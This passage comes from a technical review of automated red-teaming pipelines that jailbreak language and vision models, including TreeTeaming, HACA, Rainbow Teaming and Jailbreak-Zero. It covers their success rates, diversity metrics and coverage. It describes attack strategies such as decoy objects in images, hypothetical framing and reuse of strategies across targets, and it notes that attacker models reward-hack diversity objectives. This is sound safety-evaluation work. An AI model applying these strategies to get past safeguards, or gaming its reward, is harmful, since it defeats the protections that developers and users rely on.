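6. The failure-analysis model summarises the most common reason for failure. The pipeline stores this with the strategy's success rate.
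7. The orchestrator refines one existing strategy or adds a new one, and the pipeline tests it. The tree can hold up to 15 strategies.
8. At the end, the pipeline runs every strategy on the questions it hasn't yet tried.

One language model does three of the jobs under different instructions:

| Role | Model |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator, attack writer and failure analysis | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Image generation and editing | Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit |
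| Consistency checker | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 |

The choice in step 7 depends on a threshold that falls as N, the number of strategies generated so far, rises:

threshold = max(0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1)

At N = 6, the threshold is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. At N = 12, the first term is 0.08, so the minimum of 0.1 applies. The orchestrator goes through the strategies from most to least successful and refines the first one above the threshold that it has refined fewer than two times. If none qualifies, it writes a new strategy.

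Suppose the best strategy available for refinement worked on 10 of its 50 trial questions, or 20%. The orchestrator would write a new strategy if the tree held six strategies, but would refine this one if it held twelve. It therefore favors new strategies early in the search and refines existing ones later. Doubling the starting value of 0.4 made little difference, lowering the ASR on Gemma 3 27B from 92.0% to 89.6%.

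The categories appear to matter more, at least on GPT-4o. When Li and colleagues replaced the tree with a flat list of strategies, the ASR fell from 87.6% to 71.8% on GPT-4o, but only from 96.4% to 94.8% on the easier Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They found that the flat list led the orchestrator to propose small variations on existing strategies.

### Checking that image and text match the strategy

To test the consistency checker, Li and colleagues had a person label 200 image–text pairs.

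| Checker's decision | Carries out the strategy | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 170 | 15 |
| Reject | 3 | 12 |

The checker caught only 12 of the 27 faulty pairs. The paper emphasises that it kept 98.3% of the good pairs and that 91.9% of the pairs it passed were correct, but 86.5% of all the pairs were correct before checking.

Even so, removing the checker lowered the ASR from 87.6% to 78.8% on GPT-4o and from 92.0% to 86.2% on Gemma 3. The pairs it would have rejected succeeded only 14.6% of the time on GPT-4o. The checker also keeps the tree's records more accurate, since without it the orchestrator might abandon a good strategy because of a badly made picture. The topic filter in TAP had a similar effect.

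The checker is valuable because it improves the attacks, but it is hard to justify as a way to save money. It rejected 15 of 200 pairs (7.5%), so it saves money only if a check costs less than 7.5% of the combined cost of a target call and a judge call.

### TreeTeaming's results

Li and colleagues tested twelve VLMs with 500 harmful questions from SafeBench, 50 in each of ten categories. The mean ASR was 89.48%. It was 100% on LLaVA-1.5, 87.6% on GPT-4o and 61.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant target. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and newer models have replaced them. The newest targets in the study, two open Qwen3-VL models, had ASRs of 78.0% and 76.4%.

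TreeTeaming had the highest ASR on every target except GPT-4o, where a fixed method called MML reached 97.8%. MML alters an image and instructs the target to restore it before answering. MML never succeeded on LLaVA-1.5, because the model couldn't restore the image. An ASR of zero for an image attack may therefore mean that the target is too weak to read the image rather than that it is safe.

The comparison gives TreeTeaming more chances than most of its rivals. Li and colleagues ran each fixed attack five times per question and counted it as successful if any run worked. TreeTeaming could make five attempts with each of 15 strategies, or 75 in all. Its ASR rises as it adds strategies, so a question apparently counts as a success if any strategy works. The exception is TRUST-VLM, whose 82.04% on GPT-4o came from up to 50 rounds of refinement per test case, but on a different set of goals.

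If a judge wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless answers, and its errors were independent, then over 75 attempts per question it would report a false success on 53% of the questions the target never really answered. Li and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 agreed with the majority vote of three people on 91% of 200 responses, but its false-positive rate can't be worked out from that figure. Llama Guard 3 rarely flagged answers to plain requests (0.22% for GPT-4o). The remaining risk is that it wrongly flags the vague or partial answers that disguised requests tend to produce.

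The strategies transferred between targets much better than the finished attacks did. Image–text pairs that TreeTeaming made for DeepSeek-VL, an open model, succeeded on only 18.8% of questions when Li and colleagues sent them to GPT-4o. When they kept the strategies but had the attack writer make new pairs for GPT-4o, the ASR rose to 81.6%, only six points below a full search on GPT-4o. A tester could therefore develop strategies on a cheap surrogate target and use the expensive model only for the final attacks. Reusing a tree cut the average time per target from 11.75 hours to 6.82.

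One strategy, distracting the target with a conspicuous harmless object, was strong enough to use on its own. Adding such an object to the images of FigStep, an older attack that puts harmful text in a picture, raised FigStep's ASR from 3.4% to 87.5% on GPT-4o and from zero to 51.46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4o result nearly matches the ASR of the whole pipeline. Once the search has found a good strategy, a much simpler program can apply it.

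### An estimate of the calls to the target

Li and colleagues report running times but not the number of target calls. Their settings give an estimated upper bound, assuming that every attempt fails and that the orchestrator refines every strategy twice.

| Stage | Calculation | Maximum target calls |
|---|---|---|
| First trial of each strategy | 15 × 50 × 5 | 3,750 |
| Two refinements of each strategy | 15 × 2 × 50 × 5 | 7,500 |
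| Remaining questions | 15 × 450 × 5 | 33,750 |
| Total | | 45,000 |

Without any refinements, the total is 37,500. The true number is lower because each strategy is tried on a question only until it succeeds. If every first attempt succeeded and no strategy needed refining, the run would still take 7,500 calls, one for each combination of strategy and question.

TreeTeaming makes at most 90 calls per question on average, the same as PAIR's limit, but PAIR stops as soon as it reaches a goal. TreeTeaming tries all 15 strategies on every question, which gives a success rate for each strategy. A tester who only wants to know which questions the target will answer could stop at the first success on each question and skip much of the final stage, which accounts for three-quarters of that maximum.

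### Splitting strategies into reusable parts

*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou et al., August 2026) breaks published attacks down into 30 basic strategies, 15 for text and 15 for images. In each set of 15, five change the layout, five disguise the meaning and five alter the characters or pixels. The paper's method, HACA, combines one strategy from each of these six groups, which allows 5^6 = 15,625 combinations.

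A language model plans which text and image strategies to combine, with instructions to choose ones that support each other. A DeepSeek model writes the prompt and a description of the image, and Flux.1-dev generates the image. GPT-4.1 judges the target's answer, and the pipeline tries up to ten times per question.

HACA takes less programming than ARMs, which needs a separate program for each attack. HACA needs only a written description of each strategy, because general-purpose models carry out all of them. Zhao and colleagues don't measure how much programming this avoids, but they do measure the reduction in calls to the target model. They used 350 SafeBench questions, leaving out requests for legal, financial and health advice.

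| Target | IDEATOR | HACA |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5 8B | 81.43%, 3.15 calls | 99.14%, 1.72 calls |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 64.57%, 3.82 calls | 97.71%, 1.90 calls |

HACA also succeeded on 97.71% of questions against Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the newest commercial targets in these studies, though OpenAI has since released newer models, up to at least GPT-5.6. Zhao and colleagues list TreeTeaming among their baselines but give no results for it.

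HACA makes half as many target calls per success as IDEATOR on GPT-5, but the reduction in total calls is smaller because each attempt involves more models. A HACA attempt takes about six calls, to the planner, the prompt writer, the image describer, the image generator, the target and the judge. An IDEATOR attempt takes four. By this estimate, HACA makes about 11 calls per success, roughly a quarter fewer than IDEATOR's 15. The choice of attacker model may also explain some of the difference in success rates. Zhao and colleagues ran IDEATOR with GPT-4.1, whose safety training may have limited it as an attacker, as Chao and colleagues suspected of GPT-3.5 in PAIR.

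The high ASR also depends on repeated attempts. Against GPT-5, about 492 of HACA's 947 tallied attempts succeeded, which is 52% per attempt, compared with 97.71% per question. In nearly all its attempts, the planner chose from the same 17 of the library's 30 strategies, and it rarely or never chose the other 13.

Choosing combinations at random succeeded almost as often as planning them. On the 50 questions about illegal activities, random choice had a 94% success rate with an average of 3.24 calls, while the planner had a 100% success rate with an average of 1.90. Most of the success comes from the strategies and the models that carry them out, and the planner mainly reduces the number of attempts.

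### What the image stages add

IDEATOR, ARMs and HACA were each tested without their image attacks. The table shows how much their success rates changed.

| Pipeline and target | Text only | Text and images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEATOR on MiniGPT-4 | 86% | 94% | 8 points |
| ARMs on GPT-4o | 85.4% | 93.1% | 7.7 points |
| ARMs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.5% | 95.2% | 6.7 points |
| HACA on GPT-5 | 94% | 100% | 6 points |

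The ARMs figures are average judge scores on StrongREJECT. On the EU AI Act requests, images added 3.8 points against GPT-4o and 8.4 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The samples are small, and HACA's six-point gain amounts to three questions out of 50, but attacks did better with images in every comparison. The gain for IDEATOR may be overstated, because Wang and colleagues' text-only test used prompts written to accompany an image.

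Most of ARMs' lead over X-Teaming on Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the agent and its text attacks, not from images. X-Teaming scored 72.1%, ARMs with text attacks alone scored 88.5%, and the full version scored 95.2%, so images added only about 7 of the 23 points. Seeing its own images also helps the agent only slightly. When Chen and colleagues hid them from GPT-4o, the score fell from 95.2% to 92.1%, whereas removing the instructions to reason before acting lowered it to 82.9%.

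Image attacks alone reached 85% of goals in IDEATOR but only 24% in HACA, where the accompanying text still contained the original harmful request and GPT-5's outer safety filter could easily catch it. HACA's image-only result is therefore a poor test of requests whose harmful part is only in the picture. In IDEATOR, the target more often refused text attacks about crime, while image attacks worked less well for hate speech and self-harm.

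Whether images are worth the cost depends on the price of a target call. Against GPT-5, HACA needed 2.42 attempts (about 10 model calls) per success with text alone and 1.90 attempts (about 11 calls) with images. Per success, images saved about half a target call and half a judge call but added about two image generations and two image descriptions. A tester who only wants to reach as many goals as possible on a small budget should therefore start with text and use images for the goals that remain.

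However, counting the goals reached understates what image attacks can find. If a text attack has already reached a goal, an image attack that reaches it by another route does not raise the ASR, even though it exposes a separate fault that the developer would have to fix. For an agent that reads screenshots or scanned documents, the image may also be the only part of the input that an outsider can change.

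## Diversity of the generated attacks

An attacker can achieve a high attack success rate (ASR) with a thousand attacks that all exploit the same fault. Researchers use "diversity" to mean how much the generated attacks differ in wording, topic or strategy. The topic is the harm requested, such as fraud or hate speech. The strategy is the general method of attack, such as role-play, encoding or a false claim of authority. An attacker that paraphrases one role-play a hundred times varies only the wording.

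The kind of diversity that matters depends on what the developer wants to fix. A filter that blocks fixed phrases needs testing with many wordings, and a content policy needs testing on many topics. New strategies are the most useful for training a target model, which may otherwise learn to resist only familiar attacks.

### Four measures

The oldest common measure of diversity compares the attacks' wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score when each attack is compared with all the others. One minus Self-BLEU is high when the attacks share few phrases, so a paraphrase of an old attack counts as new.

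A second measure uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two attacks is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. For n attacks, the score is the average distance over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. It combines differences in wording, topic, strategy and length into a single number.

That number means little by itself. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured a mean distance of about 0.23 between an untrained attacker's attempts at the same request. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.27, or a distance of 0.73, between randomly composed attacks on many topics. The two studies used different embedding models, and only the second compared attacks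 on different topics.

The third measure is the number of topic clusters, which an algorithm finds by grouping the embeddings of the requests. In one run, Zymet and colleagues found 14 clusters among the successful requests, including mental health, fraud and privacy violations. The count depends on the algorithm's settings, and it stays the same whether the attacks are spread evenly or nine-tenths of them are in one cluster.

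Entropy over strategies takes the shares into account. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that use strategy i, and the list has k strategies, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

The score is 0 when every attack uses the same strategy and 1 when all k strategies are equally common. With ten strategies, an attacker that uses one for 91% of its attacks and each of the others for 1% scores only 0.22. The score's weakness is that it depends on a fixed list of strategies. Tava's program gave each successful attack the nearest of seven labels, or "other" if none was close enough, and it never used "other" in more than 27,000 successes. A labeller like this is unlikely to reveal a new strategy.

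Suppose one attacker puts ten different requests into the same role-play, and another applies ten strategies to a single request.

| Measure | One trick, ten topics | Ten tricks, one topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − Self-BLEU | Low if the role-play is long and fixed, high if the attacker rewords it | High, apart from the repeated request |
| Mean embedding distance | Often high, because the topics differ | Often lower, because the topic is the same |
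| Topic clusters | 10 | 1 |
| Strategy entropy | 0 | 1 |

If the role-play is 80 words long and each request adds ten, about 89% of the words in each attack also appear in all the others, and one minus Self-BLEU is close to 0.1. Rewording the role-play each time would raise the score sharply without adding a strategy. The embedding distance may even rank the two attackers in the wrong order for a developer looking for new strategies. Comparing only attacks on the same request, as Tava did, removes the effect of topic but doesn't separate differences in wording from differences in strategy.

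### OpenRT's diversity scores

*OpenRT*, a framework published in January 2026 by Wang, Chen and colleagues, shows how much a diversity score can depend on its inputs. They collected 37 published attack methods and ran most of them on 20 models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For GPT-5.2, they also calculated the mean embedding distance between each method's successful prompts. The attack success rate (ASR) here is per goal.

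| Method | ASR on GPT-5.2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 99.0% | 0.820 |
| Mousetrap | 97.5% | 0.174 |
| X-Teaming | 75.5% | 0.795 |
| JOOD | 65.0% | Below 0.001 |
| PAIR | 38.5% | 0.787 |
| SeqAR | 25.0% | 0.087 |
| CS-DJ | 15.0% | Below 0.001 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 0.599 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.5% | Below 0.001 |
| HADES | 0.0% | 0.604 |

Diversity scores predicted attack success poorly. EvoSynth and Mousetrap both succeeded on nearly every goal, although EvoSynth had the highest diversity score and Mousetrap had a low one. TAP's diversity score was above 0.70, but its attack success rate was only 11%.

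It is less clear whether the scores measure variety in strategy. The formula pools prompts for different goals, so some of the distance comes from the range of topics in HarmBench, which supplied the goals. An attacker that used the same short trick for every goal could score well for that reason alone. Scoring the plain requests, with no attack applied, would show how much of PAIR's 0.787 came from PAIR. Methods that put every request into a long fixed template score low, as the Self-BLEU example would suggest.

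JOOD and CS-DJ mainly alter images. Their near-zero scores probably mean that the accompanying text hardly changed from one goal to the next, and a measure based on text embeddings would miss any variety in the images.

The diversity score for Rainbow Teaming, a method designed to collect different kinds of attack, is harder to interpret. Its ASR of 0.5% would mean one success if there were 200 goals, the size of HarmBench's standard set. A single successful prompt has no other prompt to be paired with, so the formula would be undefined, and a program might return zero. Wang and colleagues instead interpret the score as a sign that the method produced virtually identical prompts for different requests.

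HADES complicates both readings because it had no successes and still scored 0.604. The formula requires successful prompts, but the published scores can't all come from successful prompts against GPT-5.2. If failed prompts counted too, OpenRT's version of Rainbow Teaming wrote almost the same text for every goal, which would suggest a problem with the implementation. Under either explanation, the score is weak evidence about the original method. Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have been a better target for this measurement, since Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 73.5% of goals there, leaving plenty of successful prompts to compare.

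### Why a reward for success narrows the attacker

Suppose an attacker uses strategies A and B equally often, and A works 40% of the time while B works 20%. The average reward is 0.3, so A's attacks are on average 0.1 above it and B's 0.1 below. Reinforcement learning makes A more common, which raises the average and puts B further below it. In a simple model where each update multiplies the odds of A over B by e^0.2, A's share is 88% after ten updates and 98% after twenty. The reward doesn't favour keeping B, even if B exposes a different fault.

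Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which slows this down. In the ideal solution, the odds of A over B are the original odds multiplied by

e^(difference in success rate / weight of the penalty)

With a difference of 0.2 and a penalty weight of 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, so B keeps about a quarter of the attacks. With a weight of 0.005, which Tava used, the factor is e^40 and B keeps almost none. Real training stops long before it reaches this solution, but a penalty that small does little to preserve variety.

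The 2022 attacker that kept using the word "invisible" had narrowed in this way. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between success and diversity in such earlier work and attributes it to overfitting.

Self-play, which trains the attacker and target together, should make attacks more diverse, because a strategy stops earning reward once the target learns to resist it. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) presents self-play as a way to discover diverse attacks, whereas training the attacker alone produces repetitive ones. However, a study from November 2026 found that an attacker's attacks can become less varied even when the target is also learning.

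### Three co-training runs, November 2026

Tava trained Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and the smaller Phi-4-mini as the target to test whether the loss of diversity reported in *Learning to Attack and Defend* would recur. The attacker received a reward of 1 when HarmBench's classifier judged an attack successful and 0 otherwise. Twice in each round, it wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and trained on the results. The target then trained to refuse a sample of the successful attacks and to keep answering harmless questions. Tava ran the experiment three times, each with 12 rounds, for a total of 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates per run.

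To track diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests after every update. The measure, attack diversity retention, is the mean distance between attacks on the same request, divided by the same figure for the untrained attacker. A value of 0.75 means the attacks have lost a quarter of their original spread. Before training, Tava decided to count diversity as reduced only if retention and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker still met several conditions on success and validity.

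| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Same, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| ASR before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| ASR after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The ASR is the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the original, untrained target. All three runs first met the criterion at the final check. In two of them, diversity initially rose well above its starting point, to 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two updates in the second. A tester who stopped early could have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

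Some of the measured decline in diversity comes from the attacks getting longer. Longer texts were closer together in the embedding space than shorter ones even before training, and by the end the average attack had grown to 1.9, 1.2 and 2.1 times its original length in the three runs. Comparing attacks of similar length removes about a fifth of the decline. The matching is imperfect because most of the later attacks in two runs fell into the longest length band, which has no upper limit. But the attacks in the second run hardly grew, and its diversity fell as far as in the others. After matching, the confidence intervals in the final checks were still below 1 but no longer entirely below 0.75.

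The attacker also changed its strategies. Over the first three updates, 53% of the successful training attacks changed the format, for example by asking for the content as a list or a translation, and 14% framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical. Over the last three updates, the share that changed the format fell to 16%, and the share that used a fictional or hypothetical framing rose to 63%.

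Runs with almost the same retention could use very different strategies. At the last update, the first run drew 79% of its successes from hypothetical framing. The third drew 32% from hypothetical framing, 30% from invented backgrounds, 19% from changes of format and 17% from attempts to override instructions. The strategy labels came from successful training attacks, while retention covered valid attacks on the other requests, so the two measures described different texts. Even so, a developer looking only at retention would have thought the two attackers equally narrow.

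The judge may have contributed to the shift, since flagging harmless fiction too easily would also push the attacker toward hypothetical framing. No one checked the successes by hand.

The study can't identify the cause because it had no comparison arm. Every run rewarded only success and used the same co-training schedule and the same changes to stabilise training. Separating the effects of these choices would require training another attacker against a fixed target, and testing a remedy would require training one with a reward for novelty. Tava also decided to stop, partly because of the budget, after seeing confidence intervals below 0.75 in every run, so the final intervals may look more certain than they should. The requests reserved for a final test remained unused.

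The result doesn't rule out what Jaques describes. An attacker could go through many strategies over a long self-play run, even if its attacks on any one request look alike at any given time. In Tava's runs, the target may also have been too weak to force the attacker to change strategy. The attacker's median success rate against the current version of the target rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. Training against several targets, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, might have kept the attacks more varied.

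### Novelty rewards and GFlowNets

Another approach is to reward novelty as well as success. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues added a novelty objective to the attacker's training. In the same year, Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks for differing from the attacker's past attempts. With this kind of bonus, a successful strategy gradually becomes less rewarding as the attacker repeats it.

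The weight of the bonus matters. Suppose that

reward = success + w × novelty

where success is 0 or 1, and novelty is the distance from earlier attacks on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Success | Novelty | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and successful | 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| New and successful | 1 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 2.4 |
| Gibberish that fails | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.8 |

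With the larger weight on the novelty bonus, gibberish receives a higher reward than a familiar attack that works. Giving the bonus only to successful attacks prevents this, but the attacker then gets no guidance from the bonus while successes are rare.

An attacker can also exploit flaws in the measure used for a novelty reward. If the measure is embedding distance, the attacker can earn the bonus by padding its text or changing the subject, without finding a new strategy. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), whose attackers reached an ASR of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against a defended GPT-5, reports that attackers tend to "reward-hack" diversity objectives. A pipeline that rewards one measure of diversity should therefore use a different one to report its results, just as it should use a separate judge for the final count.

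Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) change the training objective instead of adding a bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which is highest when the model produces only the most rewarding output. A GFlowNet learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If three attacks have rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an ideal reinforcement learner always produces the first, while an ideal GFlowNet produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

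These proportions apply to individual texts rather than strategies. If 900 wordings of one trick and 100 wordings of another all earn the same reward, 90% of the samples will use the first trick. Weak attacks can also outnumber strong ones in the samples. A million useless texts with a reward of 0.001 each will be sampled ten times as often, in total, as 100 perfect attacks with a reward of 1 each. Raising the rewards to a higher power before training reduces this problem, but it also moves the GFlowNet back towards producing only the best attacks.

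### Adaptive instruction composition

Zymet and colleagues, at the bank Capital One, vary the attacker's instructions without changing its weights. They build on WildTeaming, which provides a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics taken from the internet. WildTeaming picks a request and some tactics at random and instructs the attacker to combine them. With two tactics per instruction, there are more than eight trillion combinations, most of which fail against a well-defended target.

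Adaptive instruction composition replaces the random choice with a small neural network, which has only 2,201 weights when each instruction contains one tactic. Each trial has five steps:

1. The orchestrator draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic.
2. The network estimates the chance of success for each one and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a random score from the resulting range.
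3. The attacker, Mixtral 8x7B, writes an attack from the combination with the highest score.
4. The target answers, and Llama Guard 2 judges the answer.
5. The network trains on the verdict. If the attack worked, the orchestrator removes that combination from later trials.

Under this method, called Thompson sampling, a combination with an uncertain estimate sometimes draws a high score, so the network keeps trying unfamiliar areas. One setting controls how widely the scores vary, and Zymet and colleagues compared an exploratory version with an aggressive one that favours known successes. The table gives the ASR per attempt over 10,000 trials and the average similarity between successful attacks.

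| Target | Random | Exploratory | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2%, 0.271 | 36.3%, 0.270 | 56.7%, 0.336 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8%, 0.262 | 15.5%, 0.265 | 45.0%, 0.352 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3%, 0.266 | 24.7%, 0.269 | 55.8%, 0.353 |

The exploratory version found between 35% and 77% more successful attacks than random choice, and its attacks were no less diverse on this measure. The aggressive version found two to five times as many successful attacks as random choice, but they were less diverse.

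Counting distinct requests gives a different result. Against Llama 3 70B, the random method succeeded with 864 distinct requests, the exploratory version with 1,321 and the aggressive version with 1,052. By this count, the aggressive version is more diverse than the random method because it had many more successes. But it used each successful request more than four times on average, while the random method hardly ever repeated one.

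The aggressive version narrowed its tactics much less than its topics. Against Mistral 7B, every 500 successes included about 480 different tactics. Zymet and colleagues suggest that these targets have defences against certain kinds of request but not certain kinds of tactic. But many of these tactics may be versions of the same few strategies. When Zymet and colleagues clustered the successful tactics from the exploratory run against Llama 3 70B, they found only nine families, such as fictional framing, role-play and obfuscation.

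Adding tactics to each instruction increased the variety of topics. When the aggressive version used three tactics instead of one, its successes against Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but the number of different requests they covered rose from 1,900 to 2,725.

Some of what the network learns carries over to other models. After training against Mistral 7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of attempts against Llama 3 70B with no further training. That is nearly three times the rate for random choice, though well below the 45.0% it reached after training against Llama itself.

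These experiments used only three open models, all from 2024 or earlier, and one automated judge. The network trains on that judge's verdicts, so some of the extra successes may be the judge's mistakes, which the network learned to reproduce. The network's range is also limited because it can only recombine tactics that someone has already written into the library. For this reason, Zymet and colleagues see value in methods like AutoDAN-Turbo, which may find new tactics.

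## Coverage of risks and attack techniques

Coverage is the share of a stated list of risks or techniques for which a pipeline found working attacks. A pipeline that found working attacks for seven of ten listed risks has 70% coverage. Lists vary widely in length, and the AutoRedTeamer evaluation used a list of 314 risk categories.

A diverse set of attacks can have low coverage, because coverage is the share of a given list of risks or strategies that the attacks include, however much they differ from one another. Suppose an attacker finds 1,000 successful attacks that use many wordings and strategies but all concern fraud. On a list of ten risks, its coverage is 10%. Another attacker puts one request from each of the ten risks into the same role-play. Its ten attacks use nearly the same strategy, but they cover all ten risks. On a list of strategies, the first attacker would score much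 higher than the second.

### The same attacks on two lists

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) attacked an AI agent with prompt injections and labelled the successful ones using a taxonomy with three levels of detail. The same attacks received a different score at each level.

| Level of the taxonomy | Entries | Entries with a success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 6 | 6 | 100% |
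| Techniques | 34 | 31 | 91% |
| Sub-techniques | 132 | 78 | 59% |

Coverage is lower still when measured against a list that sorts attacks by the attacker's aim and by the defence that the attack gets around. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) combines four aims, such as harmful text or control of tools, with six defences to make a grid of 24 cells. It places AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks that Damianakis and Psounis used, in two of these cells. On that basis, the attacks that covered every class in the first list cover about 8% of the grid. The first list contains only ways of writing an injection, while the grid also includes jailbreaks, attacks through images and attacks that overload a service.

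Iyer and colleagues built their grid from 932 papers to find out what benchmarks don't test. HarmBench and two agent benchmarks together cover at most six of the 24 cells. None of the six benchmarks they examined tests attacks that disrupt a service, although one published attack of this kind made a model produce 46 times as much text.

The grid is also a flawed denominator for measuring coverage. Five cells contain no attack in the taxonomy, yet the audit counts one of them as covered by the agent benchmarks. Two people sorting the same attacks chose the same cell 86% of the time, so a score can depend on who does the labelling. Attack lists also go out of date. Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks add something to their taxonomy.

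### Rainbow Teaming's archive, 2024

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) makes coverage the goal of the search. Its archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role-play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells keeps the best prompt found so far. The idea comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search method that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of only the best overall.

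Each round has four steps:

1. The orchestrator picks a random prompt from the archive and a different cell to improve, favouring cells with weak prompts.
2. The attacker, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the prompt for the new risk and then for the new style. Code discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target answers the new prompt.
4. The judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. It repeats the comparison and swaps the order, and the prompt that wins the majority keeps the cell.

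Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons because a numerical score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, no better prompt can score higher. Moving prompts between cells also helps, because an attack that works for one risk is often a good starting point for another. In their experiments, the attacker did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or only revised prompts within their own cells.

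After 2,000 rounds, or an average of 20 candidates per cell, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the archived prompts successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues call this the attack success rate (ASR). Because each cell holds one prompt, it is also the share of cells covered by a successful prompt. The four target models were small and date from 2023 and 2024.

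The figure is accurate only if each prompt matches the risk and style of its cell. The orchestrator files a prompt under the risk and style the attacker was instructed to use, and no classifier confirms the match. GPT-4 judged only whether the answer was unsafe in general. A second judge, Llama Guard, checked whether the answer violated the intended risk category and gave similar results, but neither judge checked the style.

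Keeping one prompt per cell also hides how easily the target fails there, because a cell looks the same whether one prompt works or thousands do. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every qualifying prompt.

### Jailbreak-Zero's policies and surrogate target

Rainbow Teaming improves its prompts one at a time. *Jailbreak-Zero*, which Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, writes thousands of prompts at once and keeps those that work. It also replaces the usual list of goals, which are specific requests, with a list of policies, which each define a whole category of unsafe answers. It uses the 14 policies of Llama Guard, which include violent crimes, privacy and elections. A tester can edit a policy when the rules change instead of collecting new examples. Using policies also prevents a developer from passing the test by training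 the target to refuse a fixed set of requests.

The basic version needs no training and no human-written strategies:

1. The attacker, usually Gemma 3 27B, receives a policy and writes between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts.
2. A surrogate target, such as Llama 3 8B, answers each prompt five times.
3. The judge marks each answer safe or unsafe. A prompt passes only if all five answers are unsafe.
4. The prompts that pass go to the real target.

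Requiring five unsafe answers removes prompts that succeeded by luck or passed because of a random judging error. It doesn't help if the judge misclassifies the same kind of answer every time.

Hu and colleagues also tested the method on HarmBench's 200 goals. For each goal, the attacker wrote 1,000 prompts and two surrogates answered each one five times, producing 10,000 answers to judge. Only the 30 highest-scoring prompts went to the real target. The ASR per goal was 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024 models), compared with 39% and 3% for PAIR.

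A goal counted as reached if any of the 30 prompts worked, so false positives may have inflated these rates. But false positives can't explain most of the gap with PAIR, because PAIR can make up to 90 attempts.

### The coverage formula

For its policy tests, Jailbreak-Zero defines coverage over combinations of policy and language. With P policies and L languages,

coverage = (cells with more than N unique successful attacks) / (P × L)

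Coverage is the share of cells in which more than N unique attacks succeed, where each cell pairs one policy with one language. The attacker writes 10,000 prompts for each cell, and N is 1,000. An attack counts as unique if its overlap with every earlier success, measured in pairs of neighbouring words, is below one third. With 14 policies and 8 languages, there are 112 cells and 1.12 million prompts. If more than 1,000 unique attacks succeed in each of 84 cells, coverage is 84/112 = 0.75.

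Because of this threshold, Jailbreak-Zero's coverage shows where the target fails often, whereas Rainbow Teaming counts a cell as covered after one successful attack. A cell with 900 successful attacks counts as uncovered in Jailbreak-Zero, even though the target is unsafe there. Both scores rise if the attacker gets better or the target gets weaker, so a tester comparing attackers has to keep the target the same, and vice versa.

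Hu and colleagues tested 14 policies, only in English, and reported coverage as a share of those 14. They generated 20,000 prompts per policy and counted a policy as covered if more than 10% of its prompts succeeded. The untrained attacker covered 9 policies on Llama 3.1, 10 on Qwen 3, and 11 on both Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Within each family, coverage was the same on the larger and smaller models.

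### Coverage, diversity and resemblance to real users

Hu and colleagues measured two other properties of the attacks. Their diversity score is the average number of topic clusters among 1,000 successful prompts for a policy. Fidelity is how closely the prompts resemble real user input, which they calculate from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

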